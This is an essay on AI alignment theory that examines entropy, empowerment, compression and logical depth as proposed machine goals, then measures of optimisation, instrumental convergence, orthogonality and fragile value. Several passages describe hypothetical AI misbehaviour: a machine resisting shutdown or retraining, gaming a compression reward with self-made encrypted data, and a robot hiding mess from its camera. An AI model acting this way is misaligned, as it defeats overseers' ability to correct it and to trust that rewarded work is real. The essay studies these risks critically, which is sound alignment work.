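Causal entropy needs a longer explanation. Its inventors presented it as a link between physics and intelligence, and it comes with simulations. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, start from the idea that a system has more freedom if many different futures are open to it. They measure this by applying the entropy formula to whole paths through time instead of states at one moment:

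S_c(X, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X)

X is the present state, and the integral runs over every path the system might take from X during a time τ, called the horizon. If there are N equally likely paths, the formula reduces to k ln N. The causal entropic force then pushes the system towards states with more possible futures:

F = T_c ∇S_c

The gradient ∇S_c points in the direction where causal entropy rises fastest, and T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets how strong the force is.

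Suppose a walker in a corridor of five cells steps left or right at random, except that at either end she can only step inwards. Over two steps she has four equally likely paths from the middle cell, but only two from an end cell. Her causal entropy is k ln 4 in the middle and k ln 2 at the end, so the force pushes her towards the middle.

Wissner-Gross and Freer found the same effect in a simulated box, where the force drove a particle to the centre. They then applied the force to a simulated cart with a pole hanging from it. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced, apparently because it takes little energy to swing an upright pole to any other angle.

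The other two simulations imitate intelligence tests for animals. In one, a large disc can't fit into a tube that holds a small disc. The large disc knocks another small disc into the tube, which frees the one inside. In the other, two discs in separate compartments push down on the two ends of a string at the same time and pull an object to where both can reach it. Nobody had programmed the discs to use tools or cooperate.

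The press made large claims about the result. Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* reported the suggestion that intelligent behaviour stems from an impulse to seize control of future events. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* said the theory also explains how a world-dominating superintelligence might come about.

But real poles don't swing upright on their own, because ordinary mechanics doesn't include this force. Wissner-Gross and Freer added it to their simulations and chose which objects it acted on. In the cooperation puzzle, they also chose the masses and the drag so that pulling together would work much better than pulling alone. They suggest that a real agent could estimate the force by sampling possible futures from a model of its world. Used this way, causal entropy is a rule for making decisions, but that doesn't settle whether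 anyone should build a machine that follows it.

### Does the force exist even in the simulations?

Kappen (2013) argues in *Comment* that, under the published formula, the force should have been zero in at least the two simpler simulations. When each step depends only on the present state, the entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainties at each step. If the random noise is equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount wherever the system starts, so no state has more causal entropy than another.

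Suppose the walker in the corridor now tosses a coin at every step, and stays where she is if the coin would send her into a wall. Each step has two equally likely results, so she has four equally likely two-step paths from every cell, and nothing pushes her towards the middle. The earlier version had a force only because the ends of the corridor removed some of the randomness.

Walls could also produce a force if they destroyed any path that touched them, but Kappen notes that Wissner-Gross and Freer describe all collisions with walls as elastic, so objects bounce off and no paths disappear. His argument doesn't apply when part of the system is hidden, and he allows that this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles. Treating time as continuous doesn't straightforwardly help either, because the path entropy then becomes infinite. We could measure it relative to some reference motion,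 but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one.

Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702*, calls the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true" and says he published the main relations a decade earlier in a simpler model. This is mostly a dispute about priority, and it matters less here than Kappen's objection.

Even if the formula were repaired, it would make a poor final goal. It would give a future in which a city burns down the same weight as an equally probable one in which it doesn't. People often close off options deliberately, for instance by marrying or destroying a stock of nerve gas, and think their lives are better for it. A machine whose goal was to keep as many futures open as possible would also have reason to resist anyone who might switch it off.

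### Control, variety and other people's options

Causal entropy counts possible futures whether or not anyone can choose among them. Suppose one room has four buttons that each turn on a different lamp, and in another room one of four lamps lights up at random. Both rooms have four possible futures, but a person can choose among them only in the first.

An older measure, empowerment, captures the difference. As Kiefer (2025) explains in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, it is the most information that an agent's actions A can carry about its later observations O:

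E = max I(A; O), where I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O|A)

H(O) is the uncertainty about what the agent will observe, and H(O|A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what it did. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. The room with buttons scores 2 − 0 = 2 bits, and the room with random lamps scores 2 − 2 = 0. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) shows that one general form of empowerment amounts to a version of causal entropic forcing that counts only the variation the agent can control.

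Other researchers have kept the emphasis on variety. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) applies the causal entropic principle to groups, treating all the future paths available to an agent as equally probable. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents try to do and experience as many different things as possible over the long run. Their agent maximises

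V(s) = E[Σ γ^t (α H(A|s_t) + β H(S′|s_t, a_t))]

Here s is the agent's starting state and E is an average over its possible futures. H(A|s_t) measures the variety of the agent's actions at time t, and H(S′|s_t, a_t) measures how unpredictable the result of an action is. The weights α and β set how much each counts, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes the distant future count for less. A dead agent can do only one thing, so death scores zero and the agent tries to stay alive.

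They tested this principle in a simulated building with four rooms and food in each. An agent whose only goal was food spent most of its time beside one food source. An agent that moved at random soon starved. The agent that sought variety explored all four rooms and went straight to the food when its energy ran low. But when one room moved its occupants at random regardless of their actions, that room became more attractive as β increased. Whether the agent sought it out or avoided it depended on how much weight it gave the future. A large enough weight on unpredictability therefore brings back the problem with the random lamps.

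Kiefer argues that these agents look purposeful because of a survival instinct implicit in how their designers divide the system into actions and states. Orderly behaviour needn't involve any foresight. In *Entropically Driven Agents*, Andrecut (2025) simulated walkers that move at random on a grid and stop while they are touching at least two others. They gathered into long chains, which stretched across the grid once the walkers filled about 46 per cent of its cells, compared with about 59 per cent for walkers placed at random and left there.

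Work on seeking variety continues, for instance in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), but increasing people's options seems a more promising goal for a machine. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds on earlier proposals to have AI systems maximise the empowerment of the people they serve. It objects that the standard measure of empowerment ignores the limits of human reasoning, whether people achieve their goals, and how to combine the power of several people. It therefore proposes an objective that totals human power fairly across people and over time.

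This goal is much more attractive than causal entropy, but it is no longer purely physical. The machine has to know who counts as a human being, and its designers have to decide what makes a distribution of power fair. They took guidance on this from decision theory, social choice theory and welfare theory.

### A grid of logic gates

Some people might accept a universe without human beings if it were full of conscious minds. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi argues that consciousness corresponds to integrated information, which is roughly the information a system's parts generate together beyond what they would generate if we cut the system at its weakest point. A camera sensor made of a million separate light detectors has zero integrated information, because cutting it in two loses no information.

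In 2014, Scott Aaronson pointed out on his blog that some simple systems have very high scores. One is a large square grid of XOR gates, electronic components that output 1 when their two inputs differ and 0 when they match. If the grid has a thousand gates on each side, about a thousand connections cross the middle, so cutting it in half loses very roughly a thousand bits. Quadrupling the number of gates doubles the figure. According to the theory, a big enough grid would therefore be more conscious than any human, even if it did nothing anyone would call thinking.

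Aaronson took this to refute the theory, but Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Either way, the example counts against having a machine maximise integrated information. Gates are much easier to make than people, so the machine would probably build enormous grids. These would not be conscious if Aaronson is right, and even if Tononi is right, we would have little idea whether their experiences were pleasant. Tegmark objects to maximising consciousness for a related reason, asking whether ten billion people in unbearable pain would be better than nine billion happy ones.

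### Rewarding gains in compression

At a 2009 conference, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that the best goal for an AI would be to compress its sensory data better and better. He thought this would motivate it to do science and make art. Science works a bit like this. A century of daily positions for seven planets might take about ten million bits to record, and Newton's laws make nearly all of those bits unnecessary.

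In the question period, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that such a machine would instead build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros with a secret key, gives the machine the result, and then gives it the key. The encrypted stream looks random, and the machine can't compress it until it has the key, which might be 256 bits long and lets a short program reproduce the whole stream. A device that produced ten million bits a second would give the machine about as much reward every second as the astronomy did in total, and the machine would learn nothing about the world.

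We could try to repair the goal by counting only data that the machine didn't arrange to receive, but then we would have to say what counts as arranging. A machine that built a telescope arranged to receive starlight, and we wanted it to build the telescope.

Yudkowsky's example shows that compression should not be the only goal of a powerful machine. It does not show that compression has no value, since a person could think that a simpler explanation is good in itself while also caring about truth, beauty and friends. His main lesson is that when people examine such proposals, they think of things they already like that would increase the quantity, and seldom look for the easiest way to maximize it.

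### Logical depth, starting from human history

A LessWrong post, *Proposal*, offers logical depth as a goal for a machine that is extremely good at achieving whatever goal it has. Depth alone might lead the machine to replace people with better computers, so the post uses a description of human history, h, to tie the future to the past. If u describes the future universe, D(u) is its depth and D(u/h) is its depth for a program that receives h for free. The machine was to maximise

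f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u)

The formula does nearly the opposite of what its author intended. Suppose two futures each have a depth of 100. One continues human culture, and having h reduces the remaining work to 60. The other has nothing to do with people, so having h leaves the work at 100. The human future scores 0.6 and the other scores 1.

The author noticed that something was wrong during the discussion, and *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* gives a new formula:

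g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

Now the human future scores 40 and the inhuman one scores 0. The post argues that this rewards the machine for continuing the processes that produced humanity. It also avoids having to define what is essential about people, because h can include everything that might matter, from DNA and brain structure to culture and technology, and our values would be somewhere in h.

One commenter replied that the machine would scramble h over and over and fill the universe with the result. Such a universe would be much easier to compute with h than without it, but it need not preserve anything interesting about people. The author was not convinced, and pointed out that repeating the result would not increase the depth.

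The machine could succeed even more simply by making an archive of human history, h. In the earlier discussion, the author says that D(u/h) is roughly at least D(u) − D(h), because a program without h could always compute h first. So g(u) can never be much more than D(h). If D(h) is 40, the human future above already has the highest possible score. But a universe containing nothing of interest except one archive of h would have a depth of about 40 without h and almost none with it, so it would also score about 40. The machine would therefore have little reason to keep anyone alive after making the archive.

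Other commenters asked why the machine wouldn't put everyone in storage while it did its computing elsewhere, or torture people if pain made their brains produce more depth. Another asked whether the original formula would rank a future in which he stubs his toe slightly below one in which he doesn't. The author answered that the aim was to preserve humanity, and that people stub their toes all the time without going extinct. But the question was a good one, because if the formula can't rank small, familiar outcomes correctly, nobody can test it on a weak machine before trusting it to a strong one.

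The more serious problem may be with depth. Szabo says that depth objectively measures cost, and that calling something valuable because it was expensive is a mistake like the one in Marx's labour theory of value. He adds that, other things being equal, the simpler of two tools is better. Most of the protection for people in this proposal comes from h, and as one commenter observed, someone who could specify h could directly tell the machine not to let h cease to exist.

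### Could a longer formula describe a good world?

Taken literally, Tegmark's remark that people aren't the optimum of any well-defined physics problem is false. For any arrangement of particles, we can define a function that scores that arrangement 1 and every other arrangement 0. A world full of happy people is therefore the optimum of a function defined in purely physical terms, and so is a world full of gravel.

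His claim is much more plausible if it is about short functions, such as "maximise entropy". A function that picked out good worlds by listing their particles would be impossibly long, and we would have to know which worlds were good before we could write it. He comes close to saying this when he notes that a goodness function would have to rank more than a googolplex of possible arrangements, most of them unlike anything people have experienced.

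*Complexity of value*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, presents the thesis that a machine would need a large amount of information about what to value if it had to do the right thing without learning anything more from people. This goes further than the orthogonality thesis, that a highly capable machine could have almost any goal, which could be true even if a good goal were easy to write down.

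The article's thesis is that human values contain many independent facts, that no simple principle generates them all, and that leaving out a small part could ruin the result. In its example, a complete description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. A machine with 950 of them might achieve none of the value, rather than 95 per cent, because the missing 50 bytes held the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the happiness.

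The main argument that no simple principle will do is that most long strings can't be compressed. This is weaker than it sounds, since values aren't random strings and might, like the digits of pi, be generated by a short program. Arbital also admits that a short program might find something close to human values by repeatedly simulating the whole history of evolution, though this would take an enormous amount of computing, and vast numbers of simulated beings would live and die in the process. The failure of earlier simple proposals, and of those in this debate, is probably better evidence.

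As one of Dmytry's critics pointed out, the claim that value is complex is different from the claim that complexity is valuable. The two claims tend to conflict when we write a goal for a machine. "Maximise logical depth" is a one-line instruction, so if values need a long description, it almost certainly leaves something out, just as "maximise pleasure" does. Simple goals can also have complicated results. A machine whose only goal was to fill the universe with identical paperclips might build factories and spacecraft and develop new branches of engineering to do it, but that intricacy would not make the goal any better.

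### Do physical goals stay defined?

Tegmark may also be too optimistic about physical goals, since entropy depends on the coarse-graining. For example, Andrecut first calculates the entropy of his walkers from the chance that any one cell is occupied. That chance depends only on the number of walkers, so the entropy stays the same while they gather into chains. When he calculates it from the sizes of the clusters instead, it falls to zero if all the walkers join a single cluster. A machine told to minimise entropy would have no reason to move the walkers under the first definition, but a strong reason to gather them into one cluster under the second.

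A machine could also raise its score by changing the definition of entropy. If it can choose how to group the microstates, it can put the present microstate in a group by itself, which makes the entropy zero. The programmers have to fix the grouping to prevent this. But the machine may later discover differences in matter that their grouping ignores, as scientists in Jaynes's story did with whifnium.

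Physical theories may also change. When Carnot analysed steam engines in 1824, he treated heat as a fluid called caloric, which nothing could create or destroy. A machine built that year to collect as much caloric as possible would have had a goal stated in the best physical terms available, but caloric turned out not to exist. A goal stated in terms of "particle arrangements" could have a similar problem. In modern quantum theory, an accelerating detector in empty space registers particles that a detector moving at constant speed does not, so even the number of particles can depend on how the detector moves.

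In 2011, the researcher Peter de Blanc called this kind of problem an ontological crisis. An agent has a goal defined over the states of one model of the world, and then adopts a better model with different states. He suggested looking for a translation between the two models that makes them behave as similarly as possible, and using it to restate the goal in the new model. This might work quite well for caloric, because "collect caloric" translates fairly naturally into "collect thermal energy", but there may be no such translation for souls.

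Goals stated in human terms can also survive a change of theory. People kept caring about their friends after learning that friends are made of atoms, and later that atoms are made of smaller things. Tegmark is probably right that "entropy" is easier to define than "meaning", but neither term is guaranteed to survive a new theory.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their models should behave in long documents written in ordinary language, rather than in a formula. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which the company revised several times in 2025, sets out whose instructions take priority when they conflict. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly describes values and the reasons for them, along with a few things that the models must never do. Neither document gives the models a physical quantity to maximise.

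These documents are far shorter than a full description of human values would be, because they rely on what the models have already learned from human writing. The instruction "Be honest" works only for a reader who already knows roughly what honesty is. If "honesty" or "harm" turns out to be a confused idea, the companies can rewrite the document and retrain the models, unless the models prevent it.

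## Does strong optimisation by itself pick out a goal?

A machine that is very good at achieving its goal makes improbable things happen. Chance would almost never turn a hillside of iron ore into paperclips, but a powerful enough machine could do it to every such hillside on Earth. Low entropy and intricate structure are also improbable, so someone who values them might hope that powerful optimisation leads towards order, or even towards the good, whatever goal the machine started with. Researchers have found ways to measure optimisation, so we can check this with arithmetic.

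### Hitting a small target

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post from 2008, Yudkowsky measures a process by how small a target it hits. We need a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to count them. We then find what share of all outcomes rank at least as high as the one the process reached, and take the logarithm:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high ÷ all outcomes)

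Suppose there are sixteen possible outcomes and the process reaches the second best. Two of the sixteen rank at least that high, so the share is one eighth and the process has exerted 3 bits of optimisation. Each further bit halves that share, so a process that exerts 20 bits reaches an outcome in about the top millionth.

Someone who knows only that a process exerted 3 bits of optimisation can't tell what its goal was. There are 120 ways to choose two outcomes from sixteen, and for each pair there is a ranking that puts that pair at the top. Identifying the target pair would take about 7 further bits of information. Stronger optimisation wouldn't help, because even a process that always reached its top-ranked outcome, and so exerted the maximum of 4 bits, could have any of the sixteen outcomes at the top of its ranking.

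The same is true of a row of 100 coins. A machine that ranks rows by their number of heads and turns every coin to heads exerts 100 bits of optimisation. So does a machine that ranks one particular jumble of heads and tails above every other arrangement and produces it, although only the first machine makes the row orderly.

Yudkowsky contrasts his measure with thermodynamic entropy. He imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing the switch to "saved" leaves one possible position instead of two, so by the second law at least one bit of entropy has to go somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. Nobody minds about the photon, so things have improved by our ranking even though total entropy has not fallen. But forcing the switch to "destroyed" would produce the same amount of waste heat, so a measurement of the heat alone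 couldn't show whether the world had been saved.

He adds that optimisation is possible only because our preferences ignore most of the world. Someone who cared as much about the exact state of every stray photon as about the switch would gain nothing by setting the switch.

The measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it doesn't reflect effort or how much better one outcome is than another. Someone who presses a button and gets the best of a million outcomes scores 20 bits, while someone who works for years and gets the second best of four scores 1 bit.

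We could try to design a measure of optimisation that uses a full utility function. It would be natural to require the measure to change smoothly, rise and fall with expected utility, be zero when expected utility hasn't changed, not depend on the units of utility, and give an uncertain result the average of the scores for each possible result. But the only measures that meet all these requirements are expected utility itself, with some choice of unit and zero point. We would need to know the goal to use such a measure, so we couldn't use it to work out what the goal should be.

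### Utility as the length of a code

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has shown that maximising expected utility is equivalent to making the world easy to describe in a particular code. The choice of code specifies the goal, because it determines which states of the world have short descriptions. The result therefore doesn't imply that optimisation favours order in general, even though orderly things tend to have short descriptions.

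An efficient code gives short codewords to common things. In Morse code, for example, E is a single dot and Q takes four signals. If we assign probability q(x) to a state x, its ideal codeword is −log₂ q(x) bits long, so a state with probability 1/2 gets 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 gets 3.

We can turn any utility function u over a finite number of states into a code like this. First, we use it to define a probability for each state:

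q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all the states, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal codeword for x then has the length

−log₂ q(x) = log₂ Z − u(x)

Since log₂ Z is constant, better states have shorter codewords. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore also minimises the expected length of the description.

Now let p(x) be the probability that state x actually comes about, given what the agent does. Because log₂(1/q) equals log₂(1/p) + log₂(p/q), we can split the expected length into two parts:

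Σ p(x) log₂(1/q(x)) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)) + Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the Shannon entropy of the outcome, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. It stays the same if the best and worst states swap probabilities, so it contains no information about the goal. D(p‖q) is the divergence, the average number of extra bits needed when a code built for q is used on outcomes with probabilities p. Only the divergence depends on q, and therefore on the goal.

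### Order in the wrong place

Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, have utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 1. Then Z is 8 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 16, the code's probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the codewords are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long.

| What the agent brings about | Entropy | Divergence | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B for certain | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D for certain | 0 | 3 | 3 |
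| All four equally likely | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Probabilities that match the code | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |

Under this goal, shorter is better, so the best the agent can do is make sure of A, and the worst is to make sure of D. Entropy is zero in both cases. Leaving everything to chance would produce more disorder than making sure of D, but it would still be better.

The entropy term appears in the formula for every goal, but this doesn't give every agent a reason to reduce entropy. If an agent doesn't care what happens, all four states have the same utility, so every codeword is 2 bits long and the expected length is always 2 bits. When any one state is certain, the entropy is 0 and the divergence is 2, and when all four are equally likely, the entropy is 2 and the divergence is 0. Any reduction in entropy increases the divergence by the same amount, so the agent has no reason to prefer any state,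 orderly or not.

The agent may not be able to change the entropy. If the description includes everything, even the waste heat, the second law prevents the total entropy from falling. If the entropy is fixed, the agent can change only the divergence, so it does best by bringing the real probabilities as close as it can to the code's. It can still move disorder into the waste heat, where its code treats all states alike, as in Yudkowsky's switch example.

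The bits in this formula don't measure how strong the agent is. Doubling all the utilities would double the difference between the longest and shortest codewords, from 2 bits to 4, without changing any of the agent's choices.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, uses the same translation to connect two ways of modelling an agent, one with a utility function and the other with a "goal distribution" that gives high probability to the observations the agent is meant to bring about. In the second, the agent's utility is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities, and the agent minimises "expected free energy", a statistical quantity different from free energy in physics. The agent's designer still has to choose the goal distribution.

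### Small by which count?

To call a target small, we need a way to measure the space of outcomes. Suppose a machine that aims to make small tiles can cut squares with sides of up to 10 centimetres. It cuts one with 5-centimetre sides. If we treat all side lengths as equally likely, half of the possible tiles are at least that small, and the machine has exerted 1 bit of optimisation. If we treat all areas as equally likely, only a quarter are that small, and it has exerted 2 bits. Entropy similarly depends on how we group microstates.

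Yudkowsky's solution is to use the probabilities the outcomes would have had if no optimiser had been present. This is sensible, but it may be unclear what would have happened without the optimiser. A robot that tidies a room exerts 10 bits of optimisation if the room had one chance in 1,024 of ending up tidy without it. If the owner would have tidied the room half the time, the robot exerts only 1 bit for the same work.

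This is a good objection to treating bits as an absolute measure of strength, but it doesn't help anyone derive a goal from strength. It would be odd if a quantity that depends on a choice could determine the goal.

A defender could accept the dependence and say that the best goal is whichever one takes the most bits to achieve. The sixteen equally likely outcomes would then all tie as the best goal. If the probabilities were unequal, the machine would have to bring about whatever was least likely to happen without it, such as a world where every tossed coin lands on its edge.

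### Is everything an optimiser?

If any utility function is allowed, we can describe anything as an optimiser. A rock, for example, maximises the function that assigns 1 to staying where it is and 0 to everything else. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) notes that under a constant utility function every variable in its models counts as an agent, because everything it could do has the same utility. Descriptions like these never lead to a false prediction because we can't use them to predict anything.

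If we can find a goal to fit any behaviour, it is even clearer that optimisation in general has no particular goal. Someone could therefore say that Yudkowsky's and Wentworth's formulas are trivial and that nothing about goals follows from them, but we aren't using them to identify which things really have goals.

Yudkowsky suggests excluding rocks by attributing a goal only when it lets us describe or predict events more briefly than we could without it. Suppose 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking sequence. We could say that some mind wanted exactly that sequence, but stating what it wanted would take 30 bits and save us 30 bits in describing the tosses, so we would gain nothing. If we watch someone play chess, however, we soon work out that she is trying to win, and we can then predict that she will win many later games even though we can't predict her moves.

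Yudkowsky's rule makes it reasonable to say that a chess player has a goal and a rock doesn't. It favours goals that are short to state, but "make paperclips" is one of the shortest.

A commenter on his post adds that if we know any optimiser in the area would exert at least 100 bits of optimisation, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that no optimiser was at work, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 times.

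### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) formalise a similar idea. They measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by assuming it acts at random. The goal-based prediction can assume any level of success, from the best possible to the worst possible, and they use the level that predicts best.

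In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, knowing its goal lets us predict its choice perfectly, and it scores 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, it scores about 0.28 bits, and if it chooses at random, it scores 0. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit for the goal of getting it, because the cheese's location predicts its choice just as well. They mention that we could add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. That would fix the problem, but we would have to know which result counts as success to know when to add the sign.

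They also tested the measure in a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. When they made the agent's behaviour more random, its score fell towards zero, as it should. Then they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The score for the goal they had set fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When an algorithm instead searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares alone, which is a narrower goal than the one it had been optimised for.

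The result also depends on which variables we look at. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Behavioural measures depend on what the researcher assumes a goal is, and measures based on a system's inner workings depend on how the researcher interprets its internal states. This may be too pessimistic, since two researchers who agree on the variables should get the same score for the mouse, but only if they also agree on the candidate goals.

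When a system has been given a task, we already know which goal to test. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a language model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means that it used them fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. One task is to build towers from blocks. A model that is bad at measuring blocks may build a poor tower and still score highly if it fully uses the abilities it has. The score is useful, and it would be just as easy to measure if the task were to knock towers down.

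### Training has a direction

A defender of order could say that it's misleading to discuss the strength of an optimising process separately from its direction, because every actual process has both. Natural selection favours organisms that reproduce, and AI companies train their models towards particular kinds of behaviour.

The strength of optimisation doesn't determine its direction. Two dog breeders might each keep one puppy in eight from every generation, one choosing the largest and the other the smallest. Both apply 3 bits of selection per generation, but after many generations one has huge dogs and the other has tiny ones. To predict the result, we have to know what each breeder was selecting for.

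Even if we know what an AI's trainers were looking for, we may not know what goal the AI has. Suppose they reward a cleaning robot whenever a camera shows a tidy room. The robot might end up with the goal of tidying rooms, or of making rooms look tidy to the camera. It would behave the same way with either goal until it had a chance to hide things behind the sofa, where the camera can't see them. *Math for AI safety* says that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

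In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of why goals are harder to get right than beliefs. If a machine has a false belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", as when a bridge built on a mistaken theory of steel falls down. But if the robot's goal only resembled the intended one during training, nothing need ever go wrong by the robot's own standards. More optimisation would probably correct its beliefs about sofas and cameras without correcting its goal.

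### Different goals, the same fuel

Powerful optimisers might all be alike in one respect. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that some things are useful for almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals would probably all pursue them. He calls this instrumental convergence. His list includes staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources such as matter and free energy.

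Even a modest goal could lead a machine to acquire resources without limit. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there really were 32. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the machine would continue as long as it had no better use for the resources. A machine whose goal concerned only one small region of space could also use the rest of the galaxy to defend that region.

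Bostrom also discusses exceptions. An agent may not gather resources if doing so takes too much effort or if rivals already hold them. It may even change its goals on purpose, for example if others will cooperate only with an agent that has sincerely committed to keeping promises.

If he is broadly right, we could predict quite a lot about a powerful machine without knowing its goal, including that it would try not to waste free energy, as Ostwald recommended. But machines with different goals would behave alike only while they were gathering resources, so the similarity wouldn't show that they shared a goal. A machine built to calculate pi would eventually use its free energy to compute digits, while one built to make people happy would use it for that purpose.

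Instrumental convergence could make low entropy look like a universal value even if it has only instrumental value. A paperclip machine, for example, would use its last reserves of free energy to make paperclips.

### Would a capable mind discover what is good?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal could, in principle, go together with almost any degree of intelligence, high or low. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis implies that we cannot rely on a sufficiently intelligent machine to realise that counting grains of sand for ever is pointless, although many people expect it to.

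He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible. It doesn't imply that all of them are equally likely, or that it would be easy to give a machine the goal we want.

The thesis gets some support from Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact there is without acquiring a new final goal. Bostrom points out that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves, because a strong enough desire could override those beliefs, or a highly intelligent machine might never form them.

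A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts to discover, can object that a mind able to work out physics should also be able to work out ethics, and that anyone who fully understood that something was wrong would have a motive not to do it. On this view, a mind with bad goals does face pressure to change them, but only through its own reasoning.

Bostrom replies that a machine could be extremely good at planning and still lack the ability to grasp moral facts or be moved by them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will happen on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning around it, for example by scheduling his operations for Tuesdays.

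The realist might answer that a mind clever enough to run a galaxy would need the kind of general reflection that also leads to ethics. Parfit's example shows that a brilliant planner with strange preferences is conceivable, but it doesn't show how such a mind would develop if it kept examining its own reasons. This part of the dispute still seems open.

We don't need to settle whether the realist is right, because the claim that strength doesn't pick out a goal is weaker than the orthogonality thesis. Suppose every sufficiently capable mind does end up pursuing the good. We could then infer something about a mind's goal from its capability, but only by using a theory of how minds respond to moral facts. Similarly, if every car that drives through a town at 120 kilometres an hour is an ambulance, we can guess from a car's speed that it is going to the hospital, but only because we know this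 about the town. The number of bits alone would still be compatible with any goal. The theory also wouldn't cover natural selection, which has hit very small targets, such as eyes and wings, without a mind that could discover anything.

If capable minds did converge on the good, they might conclude that intricate order is part of it. That would be evidence for this, but nobody can cite it before it happens.

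### When the goal is slightly wrong

Yudkowsky thinks many possible goals would lead a powerful machine to fill space with tiny copies of some shape. If each object scores a point, the machine can score more by making the objects as small as the rules allow. He says the result would have no value even from a very generous and cosmopolitan point of view. He adds that giant mechanical clocks would be no better, so the lack of value doesn't come from the objects being small or simple.

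A universe like this would be extremely orderly, and producing it would take enormous optimisation. If Yudkowsky is right that it would be worthless, neither order nor optimisation is enough to make a world good. However, this is a value judgement rather than a proof, and anyone who thinks thermodynamic order is good in itself has to reject it. Vidal and Delahaye could agree that a universe of identical shapes would be worthless, since further copies add hardly any depth, but they would find it harder to dismiss a universe of clocks that were all different and took a very long time to compute.

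These goals are remote from ours. Yudkowsky has also argued that human value is fragile, so that even a goal close to ours could lead to disaster if a powerful machine pursued it. For example, if the goal included everything we care about except variety, the machine might have people repeat one perfect experience for ever. The best general argument Carlsmith has found for this claim concerns how two goals can agree in ordinary cases but differ in extreme ones.

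A simple formula shows how that could happen. Suppose the true value of having an amount x of something is x − x²/100, but a machine's goal is just to increase x. Between 0 and 20, more is better, so a machine too weak to get past 20 does a lot of good even though its goal is wrong. A more powerful machine keeps increasing x past 50, where the true value peaks at 25. The value falls back to zero when x is 100, and at 1,000 it is −9,000.

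Some errors do little harm. If the machine's goal were best satisfied at x = 40, the true value would be 24, which is almost as good as possible. This is one reason to share Carlsmith's doubts about how fragile value is. He says the argument is not airtight, because we would need to know much more about when and why the true goal and the slightly wrong one diverge. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather specific ways of being slightly wrong.

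Carlsmith's main worry is that the argument may apply to people too, since their values also differ slightly. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of blissful experiences that had no contact with reality, which Yudkowsky counts as one of the ways to lose all value. People who want to maximise happiness and people who want only to minimise suffering agree about most everyday decisions, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. If every small difference in values would ruin the future, you could trust nobody else with it, and perhaps not even yourself after a book had slightly changed your mind.

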